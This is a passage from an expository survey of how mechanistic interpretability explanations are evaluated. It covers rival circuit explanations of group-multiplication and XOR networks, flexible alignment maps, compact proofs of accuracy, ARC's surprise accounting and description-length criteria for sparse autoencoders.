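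Stander, Yu and colleagues copied this set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and found no sign of the matrices, except for a one-number version that records whether a shuffle is odd or even. They argued that the network sorts shuffles into cosets, which are subsets of a group. One coset contains every shuffle that moves the card in place 5 to place 1.

In their example, a neuron checks whether the combined shuffle belongs to this coset by adding two numbers:

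- The first shuffle moves the card from place 5 to some other place, or leaves it there. The neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 if the card is now in place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5.
- The second shuffle brings some card to place 1. The neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 if that card comes from place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5.

The sum is 0 only when the two places match, which means the card has ended up in place 1. Suppose the first shuffle moves the card from place 5 to place 2, which contributes −2. If the second shuffle then moves the card in place 2 to place 1, it contributes 2 and the sum is 0. If it instead leaves the card in place 1 where it is, it contributes 4, so the sum is 2 and the neuron becomes active. This means the card from place 5 is not in place 1. These neurons output 0 for negative sums, so the network also needs neurons with the signs reversed. Neurons for all 25 combinations of starting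 and finishing places are enough to identify any shuffle.

Stander and colleagues trained 228 networks on shuffles of five or six cards, and over 99% of the neurons at least partly sorted shuffles by coset. In 126 of the 128 five-card networks, ablating the other neurons left accuracy unchanged. Reversing the sign of one input's numbers reduced accuracy to 0%, because the numbers no longer cancelled, but reversing the signs for both inputs left it at 100%. When the researchers made the neurons turn negative sums positive instead of setting them to 0, the loss fell, which the matrix explanation does not predict.

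"Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets" argues that most of the earlier evidence fits its explanation too. If the network scores each answer by counting the cosets that answer shares with the correct one, the scores will rise and fall with the trace even though the network never multiplies matrices.

### How far a third study settled the dispute

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had found real properties of individual neurons but had not shown how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the network multiplies matrices. Stander and colleagues had left many details open, because many different sets of numbers would cancel in the right places.

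The new explanation combines the two earlier ones. The matrices in these networks rearrange a small set of points, much as turning a tetrahedron can make its corners change places while leaving it looking the same. Each neuron's input weights give the position of one point along a single direction. Wu and colleagues proved that weights have this form exactly when they have both properties the earlier teams noticed.

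Their account also explained the puzzling earlier result that networks learn one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another set of the same size. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of points. The more common set needs only five points, and so 25 neurons, while the other needs at least ten points and 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues compared the explanations by trying to use each one to prove a minimum accuracy for a network without running every input. The coset explanation gave a minimum of 0% for all 100 networks they trained, which is true of any network. The combined explanation gave almost 100% for about half of them and 0% for the rest. In many of the networks where it failed, they found that some pairs of points had no neuron, or that the neurons did not all use the same direction. They claim to understand only about half of the networks.

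Wu and colleagues warn that a failed proof is not strong evidence against an explanation, because whoever translates the explanation into a proof may do it badly. But they repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which they knew the coset explanation could not be right, and the results went in the same direction. So passing those interventions was weak evidence for the coset explanation, although failing them could have counted against it.

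*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* attributes the conflict to inconsistent methods. But both teams had trained the same networks on the same task, so a larger problem seems to be that much of the evidence fitted both explanations. Closer study of how the neurons combine later resolved much of the disagreement.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

More research may still leave more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether explanations are identifiable, meaning that only one fits the data and meets the stated criteria. It uses networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations.

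Their main example is a network that calculates XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They searched for explanations in two ways:

- Starting with circuits, they found every part of the network that gives the right answers on its own. They then found every way of labelling its neurons as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", that fits the neurons' activations.
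- Starting with algorithms, they wrote down a formula for XOR and looked for neurons that hold its intermediate values. A match is perfect if copying those neurons' activations from one input to another always changes the output as the formula predicts.

The search by circuit found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 labellings each, or 45,543 explanations in all. The search by algorithm tried only two formulas and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

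Larger networks had more explanations. As the researchers increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 when they searched by circuit, and from 8 to 3,700 when they searched by algorithm. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between neurons and a formula, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. The counts for circuits are too low because the researchers skipped the largest circuits to save time.

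Changes to the training helped only a little. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations for each gate, but going beyond four gates made no significant further difference. Training to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of formulas that fitted, but not the number of circuits. Adding random noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but increased the average number of labelled circuits from 107,000 to 285,000.

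Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that language models may be different, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks has to show why.

These counts probably exaggerate the number of real rivals. For another XOR network of the same size, the researchers tested 56 formulas and four passed. Two of those were:

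- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- not ((A and B) or (neither A nor B))

The researchers matched both formulas to the same neurons. Where one formula has "A and B", the other has its opposite, so the two explanations differ only in which activations represent 1 and which represent 0. Most people would count them as one explanation.

Other differences are real. The first formula has two perfect matches, which place "A or B" in different neurons. Each match leaves out the neuron the other uses, but copying either neuron's activation changes the output, so neither match can be the whole mechanism. The test doesn't detect this because it checks only the neurons an explanation includes. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal reason for leaving a component out, which would rule out both matches as complete explanations. Their test for circuits is also lenient, since it requires only the right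 outputs and omits Wang and colleagues' tests for completeness and minimality. Stricter tests would leave fewer explanations, but possibly still more than one.

### Maps that can match any algorithm

Méloux and colleagues looked for each intermediate value in particular neurons. But a network may spread a value across a whole layer, so researchers often use an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the layer's activations as a new list of numbers. If the explanation is right, some of these numbers hold the value. Researchers copy them from one input to another, then reverse the map to recover ordinary activations. As in the MIB benchmark, the score is the percentage of swaps that have the predicted effect.

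Distributed alignment search, which did best in that part of the benchmark, learns a map of this kind. It normally uses a linear map, which amounts to choosing new axes for the activations. However, the definition of causal abstraction, the theory behind the test, does not require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be as complicated as we like. They proved that a perfect map then exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, given five assumptions:

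1. It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is for sentences.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, there are activations that would make the network give each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain why this is possible. If every input produces distinct activations, the map can identify the input from them and compute the algorithm's intermediate value. If the network can produce every output, the map can also turn the swapped numbers into activations that produce whatever output the algorithm requires. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network's own mechanism hardly matters. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

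They also tested maps that a computer can learn in practice, including in an experiment with the name-prediction task and Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one intermediate value, which recorded whether the person giving something was the first or the second of the two people named. With a flexible map that was a neural network, the algorithm matched models with random parameters perfectly, although those models could not do the task. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so this result goes beyond what they had proved. With a linear map, the match was close to perfect only for the fully trained model, and it improved roughly as the model's performance improved.

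Two other results are more encouraging. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on different names, it scored badly. In another task, the network had to judge whether two pairs of items were alike, meaning that the items were equal in both pairs or in neither. An algorithm that began by copying the first item scored about 50% however complicated they made the map. Sutter and colleagues think a larger map would have matched this algorithm too, so the test may have rejected it only because their map was too small.

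### Who chooses the restriction

The obvious response is to restrict the map. Sutter and colleagues say a linear map may be advisable if there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do so. Researchers never settled a similar argument about how complex a probe should be.

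Independent evidence about how a network stores information is hard to get, because the methods for finding it already rest on assumptions about the answer. Sutter and colleagues felt that their results favoured linear storage, since the linear map followed the model's performance more closely, but they could not justify this formally. There is also growing evidence that networks store some concepts nonlinearly. A linear map could miss such a concept, and a researcher might then reject a true explanation.

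The analyst therefore chooses the restriction, but researchers can test that choice. The flexible map fails a negative control, because it does as well on an untrained model as on a trained one. It also fails on new names. Both failures are good reasons not to use it as evidence about what the trained model learned, and neither depends on assuming that information is linear. The same checks may leave several acceptable maps, and even a strict restriction does not guarantee a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues matched formulas only to particular neurons and still found hundreds of perfect matches.

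### The same problem in biology

Philosophers of biology have discussed a similar difficulty. The "new mechanists", who include Carl Craver and William Bechtel, hold that many explanations in biology describe how the organised parts of a system produce some behaviour. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, objects that a great many descriptions meet this standard but only a few of them explain anything.

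Her example is a nerve cell that releases chemical signals when it receives them. In the textbook explanation, the incoming chemicals open channels in the cell's membrane, charged particles flow in, and an electrical change travels along the cell and triggers the release. She then gives three descriptions that are also true but explain badly:

- The incoming chemicals make the membrane vibrate slightly, and the release follows. The vibration always occurs but is only a side effect.
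- The cell consists of four large chunks, and a change in each chunk causes a change in the next.
- The cell consists of a vast number of atoms, and the description follows all of them.

Mechanists have an answer to each of these. Craver and others treat a cause as something we could in principle use to control its effect. Preventing the vibration would not prevent the release, so the vibration is not part of the explanation. Mechanists would reject the four chunks because an explanation should divide a system "at its joints" and not arbitrarily. Many would reject the description of the atoms as too detailed, and some say an explanation should describe the level just below the behaviour.

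Franklin-Hall calls all three standards promissory notes. This seems too harsh for the causal standard, which clearly settles the case of the vibration in her example. But the causal standard can't exclude the description in four chunks, since changing one chunk really would change the next. To exclude it, mechanists have to say what makes one way of dividing a system into parts the right one.

An alignment map raises the same question because it determines what counts as a part of the network. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps produce parts that researchers can use to control the output exactly as the algorithm predicts, even in an untrained network. Craver's answer therefore cannot exclude these parts, and requiring the map to be linear is a proposal about how the network really divides into parts.

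Her case also differs from the networks in that all four descriptions of the nerve cell are true, and a biologist could accept them together. Méloux and colleagues count explanations as rivals only if they have the same aim and simplify the network in the same way, but differ on the algorithm or where it is.

### Non-uniqueness and the egalitarian case

Laudan's distinction explains why some of these results are more serious than others. The counts from tiny networks support non-uniqueness, since several explanations satisfy the criteria equally well, but the criteria still exclude many others. In the network where researchers tested 56 formulas, all 56 calculate XOR correctly. Yet 52 failed the criteria, so a researcher who had proposed one of them would have learned that it was wrong.

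Sutter and colleagues come close to proving, for one rule, the egalitarian thesis that no theory is better supported than its rivals. The rule allows any map between an algorithm and the network, and under their assumptions every algorithm that gives the right outputs passes the test perfectly. The rule then excludes only algorithms that give the wrong outputs, which we could have rejected without looking inside the network. This is a reason to drop the rule or to add others, such as the test with new names, but it does not make all explanations of the network equally good.

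### When it does not matter which explanation is right

Having several explanations is harmless if they all agree on the prediction that matters. XOR has only four possible inputs, and every surviving explanation gives the right output for all four, so someone who only wants to predict the outputs can use any of them. Méloux and colleagues call this a pragmatic view, in which an explanation must be useful for prediction or control but need not be unique. They compare it with physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same results.

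Whether it matters which of two rival explanations is right can depend on how the model will be used. Suppose one researcher thinks that GPT-2 small discards the name that occurs twice, and another thinks that it discards the name of the person who is giving. Both expect the model to produce the right name for the usual sentences. If an extra sentence repeats the right name as well, only the first researcher expects more mistakes, and Wang and colleagues found that such sentences do cause many more. Someone using the model on ordinary sentences of this type could have accepted either explanation, but for longer stories, in which names often recur, they would have needed to know which was right.

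If we can list every explanation that passes the tests, we can easily check whether they agree. Nobody can do that for a large language model, so agreement among the explanations that researchers happen to have thought of is weaker evidence. A reviewer can still ask whether anyone has looked for another explanation that passes the same tests but makes a different prediction about the intended use. If someone finds one, the next experiment to run is one that tests where the predictions differ.

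## Proof length and description length as measures of an explanation

When several explanations pass the same tests, a researcher may prefer the simplest. But people can judge simplicity differently, as Kuhn's astronomers did. Some interpretability researchers try to avoid this by measuring simplicity as a number, such as the length of a proof or the number of bits in a description.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

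Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, test an explanation by using it to prove that a network reaches a certain accuracy. The proof has two parts. The first is a computation that takes the network's parameters and produces a number, b. The second is a mathematical argument that, for any network of the same design, b is never higher than the true average score:

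average score over all inputs ≥ b

The argument is short compared with the computation, so the researchers measure the proof's length by the amount of arithmetic in the computation. A good proof is short and gives a tight bound b, meaning one close to the true score.

Proving that a network is at least 0% accurate takes no work. A brute-force proof, which runs the network on every input, gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding, but it is very long. An explanation is useful if it leads to a much shorter proof that still gives a good bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents this as a way to judge any explanation of a mechanism, whichever method produced it.

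A proof also removes the need to choose what replaces the parts an explanation leaves out, a choice that an ablation test requires. The proof has to hold whatever those parts do, so it in effect gives them the values that would harm the network most. Gross and colleagues call this "pessimal ablation".

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small networks to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, are few enough to check them all. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

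The networks all work in much the same way. A single attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so 60 gets vastly more attention than 10 does.

A brute-force proof doesn't use this mechanism. The next proof, called the cubic proof, uses the network's design to check fewer cases. To cover the input 10, 60, 20, 30, it checks simpler inputs with the same largest and last numbers but at most one other value, such as 10, 60, 10, 30 and 20, 60, 20, 30. If the network gets all the simpler inputs right, it must get the original right. If it gets any of them wrong, the proof counts the original as wrong, although the network may get it right.

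The shortest proofs, called sub-cubic, also use how the head distributes its attention. Numbers much smaller than the largest get very little attention, so the proof groups them and assumes that the most harmful one is present.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
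| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 34.9% |

The cubic proof takes about 4 million times less arithmetic than brute force, and its accuracy is less than 5 percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof takes about 16 times less arithmetic than the cubic proof, but its accuracy is another 25 points lower.

The refinement in the table concerns quantities that depend on each other. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts. When y is 1, the first part is 5 and the second is 0. When y is 2, the values are swapped, so the sum is always 5. A proof that takes the lowest value of each part separately shows only that the score is at least 0, because it treats y as 2 in the first part and 1 in the second. If the researcher first moves everything that depends on y into one part, the proof shows that the score is at least 5. Knowing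 where to do this in the network doubled the proven accuracy with a proof of about the same length.

Gross and colleagues also found signs that, for proofs of the same length, a more faithful explanation gives a better bound. Some of their proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. Networks that fitted this assumption more closely had higher bounds, but the fit accounted for only 41% of the variation even for the type of proof with the clearest trend.

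### Small errors that add up

Every explanation of a network leaves out some of its numbers, and these often look like noise. A proof must still hold if they combine in the worst possible way.

Suppose 100 parts of a network each raise or lower a score by 1, and the right answer leads by 50. If the parts are unrelated, most of their effects cancel and the total is rarely more than 30, so the network is almost always right. But a proof that uses no information about how the parts are related must allow for a total of 100, so it can't show that the network is right on even one input.

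Gross and colleagues encountered this problem even in their small networks, which calculate attention by multiplying several matrices. Replacing the product with a simpler matrix caused only a small error. When they instead simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

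### Attempts on other networks

Wu and colleagues calculated their accuracy bounds for group multiplication with a program that takes both the network and an explanation of it. The program checks whether the neurons have the structure described in the explanation, then computes a bound from an idealised version of the network. If the explanation is wrong, the bound can be low, but it is still valid. For a network with m neurons and a group of size g, the computation is proportional to mg². Running every pair of inputs would take computation proportional to mg³, because each of the g² pairs needs g output scores. For the group made up of the 120 ways of shuffling five cards, running every pair would therefore take roughly 120 times as much computation.

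A complete description of a network may not save any work. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) discusses networks that do arithmetic on numbers that wrap round, like the hours on a clock. Earlier researchers had described part of one such network by working out what it did for every input. The paper objects that this description provides no compression and little insight, and that the method is infeasible with many more inputs.

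For larger models, a major obstacle is that researchers have had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a more general method that uses a crosscoder, a type of sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of several layers from one set of latents. The proof moves through the network one layer at a time:

error limit at this layer = K × error limit at the previous layer + new error

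K is the largest factor by which a layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and every layer adds a new error of 1, the limit on the total error is 1 after the first layer, 3 after the second and 1,023 after the tenth.

Some of the new error comes from features that affect the same neuron, because their joint effect can differ from the sum of their separate effects. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the strongest feature made up 30% of the total feature input to a neuron on average. The researchers changed the crosscoder's training to discourage such overlaps. This raised the figure to 80% but increased reconstruction error by about 20%. The trade-off was similar in models of very different sizes. Their method can give useful bounds for a single layer, but not yet for a whole model.

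### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which helped fund the work by Gross and colleagues, does not expect proofs to work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that proof is too strict a standard, because it is very hard to prove that something has no hidden structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are 0, although that is a sensible estimate.

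ARC proposes heuristic explanations instead. A heuristic explanation gives a best guess, on the assumption that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out. One of ARC's examples is a sum of 20 digits, each with the expected value of a random digit, 4.5. The first estimate is 20 × 4.5, or 90. If the first two digits turn out to be 9 and 8, the estimate rises to 9 + 8 + 18 × 4.5, or 98, and it becomes exact once all the digits are known.

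ARC produced a heuristic explanation of the network that finds the largest of several numbers. It roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst, and its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds are. However, the true accuracy may be lower than the estimate, which can't happen with a proven bound.

### Surprise accounting

Without a proof, researchers need another way to judge how good an explanation is. ARC suggests adding two amounts of surprise:

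total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first amount is the number of things in the explanation that just happen to be so. The second is how unlikely the behaviour still seems to someone who has the explanation. Both are measured in bits. An event with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so heads on a fair coin toss has 1 bit.

ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates, which combine true and false values. A tiny version is "(A and B) or (not A or not B)". This is always true, because the second half is the exact opposite of the first. ARC's circuit follows the same pattern with eight inputs, and outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of them. ARC explains it in stages:

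1. With no explanation, each output is like a coin toss, so 256 "true" outputs have 256 bits of surprise.
2. The last gate is an "or" gate, which gives "true" for three of its four possible inputs. It takes 1 bit to specify "or" instead of "and". Each output now has log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits of surprise.
3. The "not" gates in the two halves follow a pattern, which takes 15 bits to specify. The chance of "true" rises from 75% to about 78%.
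4. Wherever one half has an "and" gate, the other has an "or" gate. This takes another 7 bits and shows that the halves are exact opposites, so no surprise remains.

| What the explanation includes | Bits to state it | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The last gate and the "not" gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| All the gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

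ARC had built the circuit by choosing one half at random and making the other its opposite, so there was no reason to expect a better explanation. More generally, ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with how much optimisation went into producing the behaviour. If the two match, researchers can stop looking for a better explanation. If a network has only memorised unrelated facts, the best explanation may be a table of those facts.

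Gross and colleagues measure proof length and tightness of the bound separately, so anyone choosing between a short proof with a loose bound and a longer proof with a tighter one has to decide how much extra length the tighter bound justifies. Surprise accounting avoids this by expressing both quantities in bits, but people may still count the bits differently. In the example, including the "not" gates improves the total by only 0.08 bits, so anyone who counted 16 bits for this pattern instead of 15 would prefer the explanation without it. The full explanation is far enough ahead that a one-bit change would not affect its ranking.

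### Competing with random sampling

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets a more practical target. Researchers can estimate a network's average output by running it on random inputs. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, roughly the network's own size or smaller, that would let an algorithm estimate this average at least as accurately in the same time. In the first version of the conjecture, the explanation could simply contain the answer, so ARC requires the algorithm to do well on average across randomly chosen questions about the network.

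The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must not assume that unchecked inputs behave like the ones it has checked. Suppose a network has 1,024 possible inputs, and a rough explanation suggests an average output of 0. The algorithm checks 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. Someone using random sampling would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic algorithm would estimate 100/1,024, or about 0.1, until it had an explanation of why the other outputs should also be 1.

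These explanations are not meant for people to read, and ARC expects some to be as large and incomprehensible as the network they explain. They could be adequate for estimating how often a model fails, but not for helping a scientist understand how it works.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) reports success with one kind of network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network made of layers of neurons. For MLPs with random parameters and four hidden layers of 256 neurons, ARC's algorithms estimated the expected output more accurately than sampling did over a wide range of amounts of computation, and sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The underlying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), suggests that further work could make it much more efficient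 to train networks to avoid rare but serious errors.

The method does not yet work for trained networks, where structure that the algorithm ignores can become important. Even very small trained networks are difficult to explain fully. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) collects networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters as test cases. In June 2026 an ARC researcher, writing in a personal capacity, said that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify structure and use it in an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

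In *Returning to ARC*, also from 2026, ARC's new executive director gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete. The plan assumes that all computational behaviour has a good explanation, which the director thinks very likely, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than producing the behaviour, which the director thinks less likely than not. If the plan fails, there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

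### Description length for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem with simplicity. Researchers usually want an autoencoder to reproduce activations accurately with as few active latents as possible. Ayonrinde and Pearce (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, point out that this goal favours extremely long lists of latents. It can also split one useful concept into many narrow ones, a problem called feature splitting.

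One proposal is to treat an autoencoder as a way of sending activations to someone else, with some error allowed. On this view, a good explanation is accurate and takes few bits to send. This follows the minimum description length principle, which favours the model that gives the shortest overall description of the data.

Description length can favor a different autoencoder than a count of active latents does. Suppose one autoencoder has 1,024 latents and uses 20 at a time. Identifying a latent takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If recording how active the latent is takes another 6 bits, describing each activation takes 20 × 16, or 320 bits. A second autoencoder has about a million latents and uses only 15 at a time. Identifying one of them takes 20 bits, so describing each activation takes 15 × 26, or 390 bits, which is more than the first autoencoder needs even though the second is sparser.

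Ayonrinde and Pearce tested their approach on images of handwritten digits. The best latents represented significant line segments rather than small fragments or whole memorised digits. This fits the example above, since memorised digits need a very long list of latents and small fragments need many latents per image.

They also argue that people should be able to understand each feature separately, a property they call independent additivity. Without it, even a short description could be hard to use, because the meaning of one feature would depend on which others were active.

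The measure depends on how precisely the description records each latent's activity. If recording each latent's activity takes 30 bits instead of 6, the first autoencoder needs 800 bits and the second needs 750, so the second now gives the shorter description. A short description of the activations also does not show that the network uses the features in that description. Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders reproduced activations fairly well even though most of their features were wrong.

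### How objective these measures are

A computer can check each step of a formal proof, so two people who accept the same rules of logic can't reasonably disagree about whether it is valid. Validity therefore leaves less room for judgment than most of Kuhn's criteria. But someone still has to choose what to prove, for which inputs, and how to measure the proof's length.

Gross and colleagues' method works for any score that researchers can define formally. It is easy to define a score for whether a model picks the largest of four numbers, but much harder to define one for whether an answer is harmful. ARC considers using other AI models to detect catastrophic outputs, but acknowledges that a more capable model might fool these detectors.

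A bound on average accuracy applies only to the mixture of inputs assumed in the proof. Gross and colleagues assumed that every sequence of four numbers was equally likely. Their explanation fails for numbers below about 7, which the head does not copy reliably. Only 2,401 of the 16.8 million sequences consist entirely of such numbers, so they hardly affect the average. But they are the only sequences that matter to someone who enters only numbers from 0 to 6. With a real model, researchers would have to learn what people ask it, which the researcher at ARC notes they can do only by observation.

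Which explanation reflects a better understanding can also depend on how length is measured. Gross and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations in each proof and estimated how many numbers it left unexplained. One variant of the sub-cubic proof needed about twice as much arithmetic as the standard version but left about half as many numbers unexplained.

The shortest description may not be a useful explanation. The ARC researcher gives the example of AlphaZero, a neural network that learned board games without studying human games. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the random numbers used in training are enough to reproduce the network. That description is very short, but anyone who wanted to know why AlphaZero made a particular move would have to repeat the training and then study the result. ARC is considering whether to add longer descriptions that take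 less time to run, which would require deciding how much time to allow.

### Rare but dangerous behaviour

A model with high average accuracy can still fail on rare inputs. The cubic proof's bound of 95.31% leaves almost 790,000 sequences on which the network might be wrong. A model that behaves dangerously on one input in a million and perfectly on the rest is 99.9999% accurate, so a proof that it is at least 99% accurate does not rule out the danger. Researchers could instead try to prove a limit on how often the dangerous behaviour occurs, but this would be useful only if the errors in the proof added up to less than the risk they wanted to exclude.

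Random testing has difficulty with rare behaviour too, because the tests may never trigger it. This is one reason ARC is interested in estimates that do not depend on sampling. For random networks, ARC's algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could usefully detect with similar computing effort, with an error of less than 30%. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes an earlier project on small trained language models, which also found that methods using a network's internals can beat simple sampling.

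ARC illustrates the possible advantage of an explanation over random testing with a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If an explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that probability by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ samples, whereas estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about 3 million in total.

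The estimate depends heavily on the conditions being independent. If the explanation has missed a common cause that always makes them occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A proof would have to rule out such a cause, but a reviewer who relies on a heuristic estimate needs to know how thoroughly anyone has looked for one.

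## Combining criteria that disagree

People choosing between explanations usually care about more than one criterion, such as accuracy and brevity. Kuhn observed that such criteria can favour different theories. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define many criteria for interpretability, most of them with formulas, but do not say how to combine them. A theorem from economics suggests that no method of combining criteria is fully satisfactory if we know only how each criterion ranks the candidates.

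### A filter for valid explanations

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi first ask whether an explanation is valid. It has to meet four conditions, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi set out in a companion paper:

- Model-level: it is about the network itself, not about the software around it, such as the procedure that picks each word from the model's probabilities.
- Ontic: it refers to things that really exist in the network.
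- Causal-mechanistic: it traces an unbroken chain of causes that ends in the behaviour.
- Falsifiable: it makes predictions that a test could show to be wrong.

An explanation can refer to real things without giving a chain of causes, as in "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms." It can also give a chain of causes that includes something that doesn't exist, like the aether in "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk."

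An explanation that fails any one condition is inadequate. This rule excludes mere correlations, but people can still disagree about borderline cases, such as whether a direction found with a flexible alignment map really exists in the network.

A complete record of the network's arithmetic on an input also passes the filter, because it meets all four conditions. It is perfectly accurate but as complicated as the network itself, so nobody wants it as an explanation. We need further criteria to reject it.

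### The virtues and their formulas

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these further criteria explanatory virtues, meaning properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They take them from Bayesian reasoning, Kuhn's list, the physicist David Deutsch and Hempel's account of explanation by general laws. In the formulas below, E is the explanation and x is the set of observations x₁ to xₙ:

- Accuracy: P(x | E). This is how probable the observations are if the explanation is true.
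- Precision: the average of log P(x | E) over possible observations. This is higher if the explanation makes narrower predictions.
- Unification: the average of log [P(x | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E))]. This is how much the explanation tells us about the observations together, beyond what it tells us about each one alone.
- Parsimony: the number of entities in E.
- Conciseness: the length of E in bits, for someone who already knows the background theory.
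- Complexity: the length of the shortest computer program that produces E.
- Hard to vary: E is at a local maximum of log P(x | E) − k(E), where k is a measure of complexity. In other words, no small change to the explanation improves its accuracy by more than it adds to its complexity.

Parsimony, conciseness and complexity are three ways to measure simplicity, and lower is better for all of them.

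Suppose a true explanation gives two names an equal chance of being the model's next word. Its precision is −1 bit. An explanation that gives one name a 99% chance and the other a 1% chance has a higher precision, about −0.08 bits.

As an example of unification, suppose two neurons are each active on half of all inputs. An explanation that treats them separately gives a probability of 1/4 to both being active, while one in which a single feature switches both on gives 1/2. This doubles the probability, so the second explanation has 1 bit of unification.

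"Hard to vary" is Deutsch's idea. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad when her daughter visits the underworld each year. Anyone could change the characters, or leave them out, and still predict a yearly winter. The explanation that the earth's axis is tilted has no details that can be changed or removed in this way, and it also correctly predicts that the seasons are reversed in the southern hemisphere.

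Suppose an explanation has a log accuracy of −10 bits and a complexity of 20 bits, so its score is −30. Adding an exception raises the log accuracy to −8. If the exception takes 5 bits to state, the score falls to −33 and the original explanation is better. If it takes 1 bit, the score rises to −29, so the original was not hard to vary.

Other virtues include consistency, the use of general laws, and fruitfulness, which is the probability an explanation gives to data that researchers did not have when they produced it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between valid explanations.

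### What someone has to choose

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give formulas so that everyone can calculate each virtue in the same way, but most of the formulas need further choices before anyone can use them.

Even accuracy can be calculated only if the explanation assigns a probability to the data, and most do not. For example, GPT-2 small occasionally favours the wrong name in Wang and colleagues' sentences. An explanation under which the model always favours the right name assigns a probability of 0 to any data set that contains a mistake, so its accuracy is 0. To avoid this, a researcher has to add an allowance for error, and the score then depends on how large the allowance is.

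Precision and unification are averages over possible observations, so someone has to decide how likely each observation is. The framework also includes the explanation's prior probability, which someone has to supply.

The three measures of simplicity may rank explanations differently. To measure parsimony, we have to decide what counts as an entity. Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 entities if we count attention heads, but many more if we count the connections between them. Conciseness depends on the code used to express the explanation and on what the reader already knows. Complexity depends on the programming language, and people have to estimate it because no program can calculate it for every description.

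Whether an explanation is hard to vary depends on the measure of complexity and on which changes count as small. It is also unclear how the formula treats a small change that leaves the score the same. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate the complete record of a network's arithmetic as easy to vary, because a small change to one of the network's parameters usually makes little difference to its performance. But such a change would leave the score about the same rather than raise it, so the formula does not clearly support their rating.

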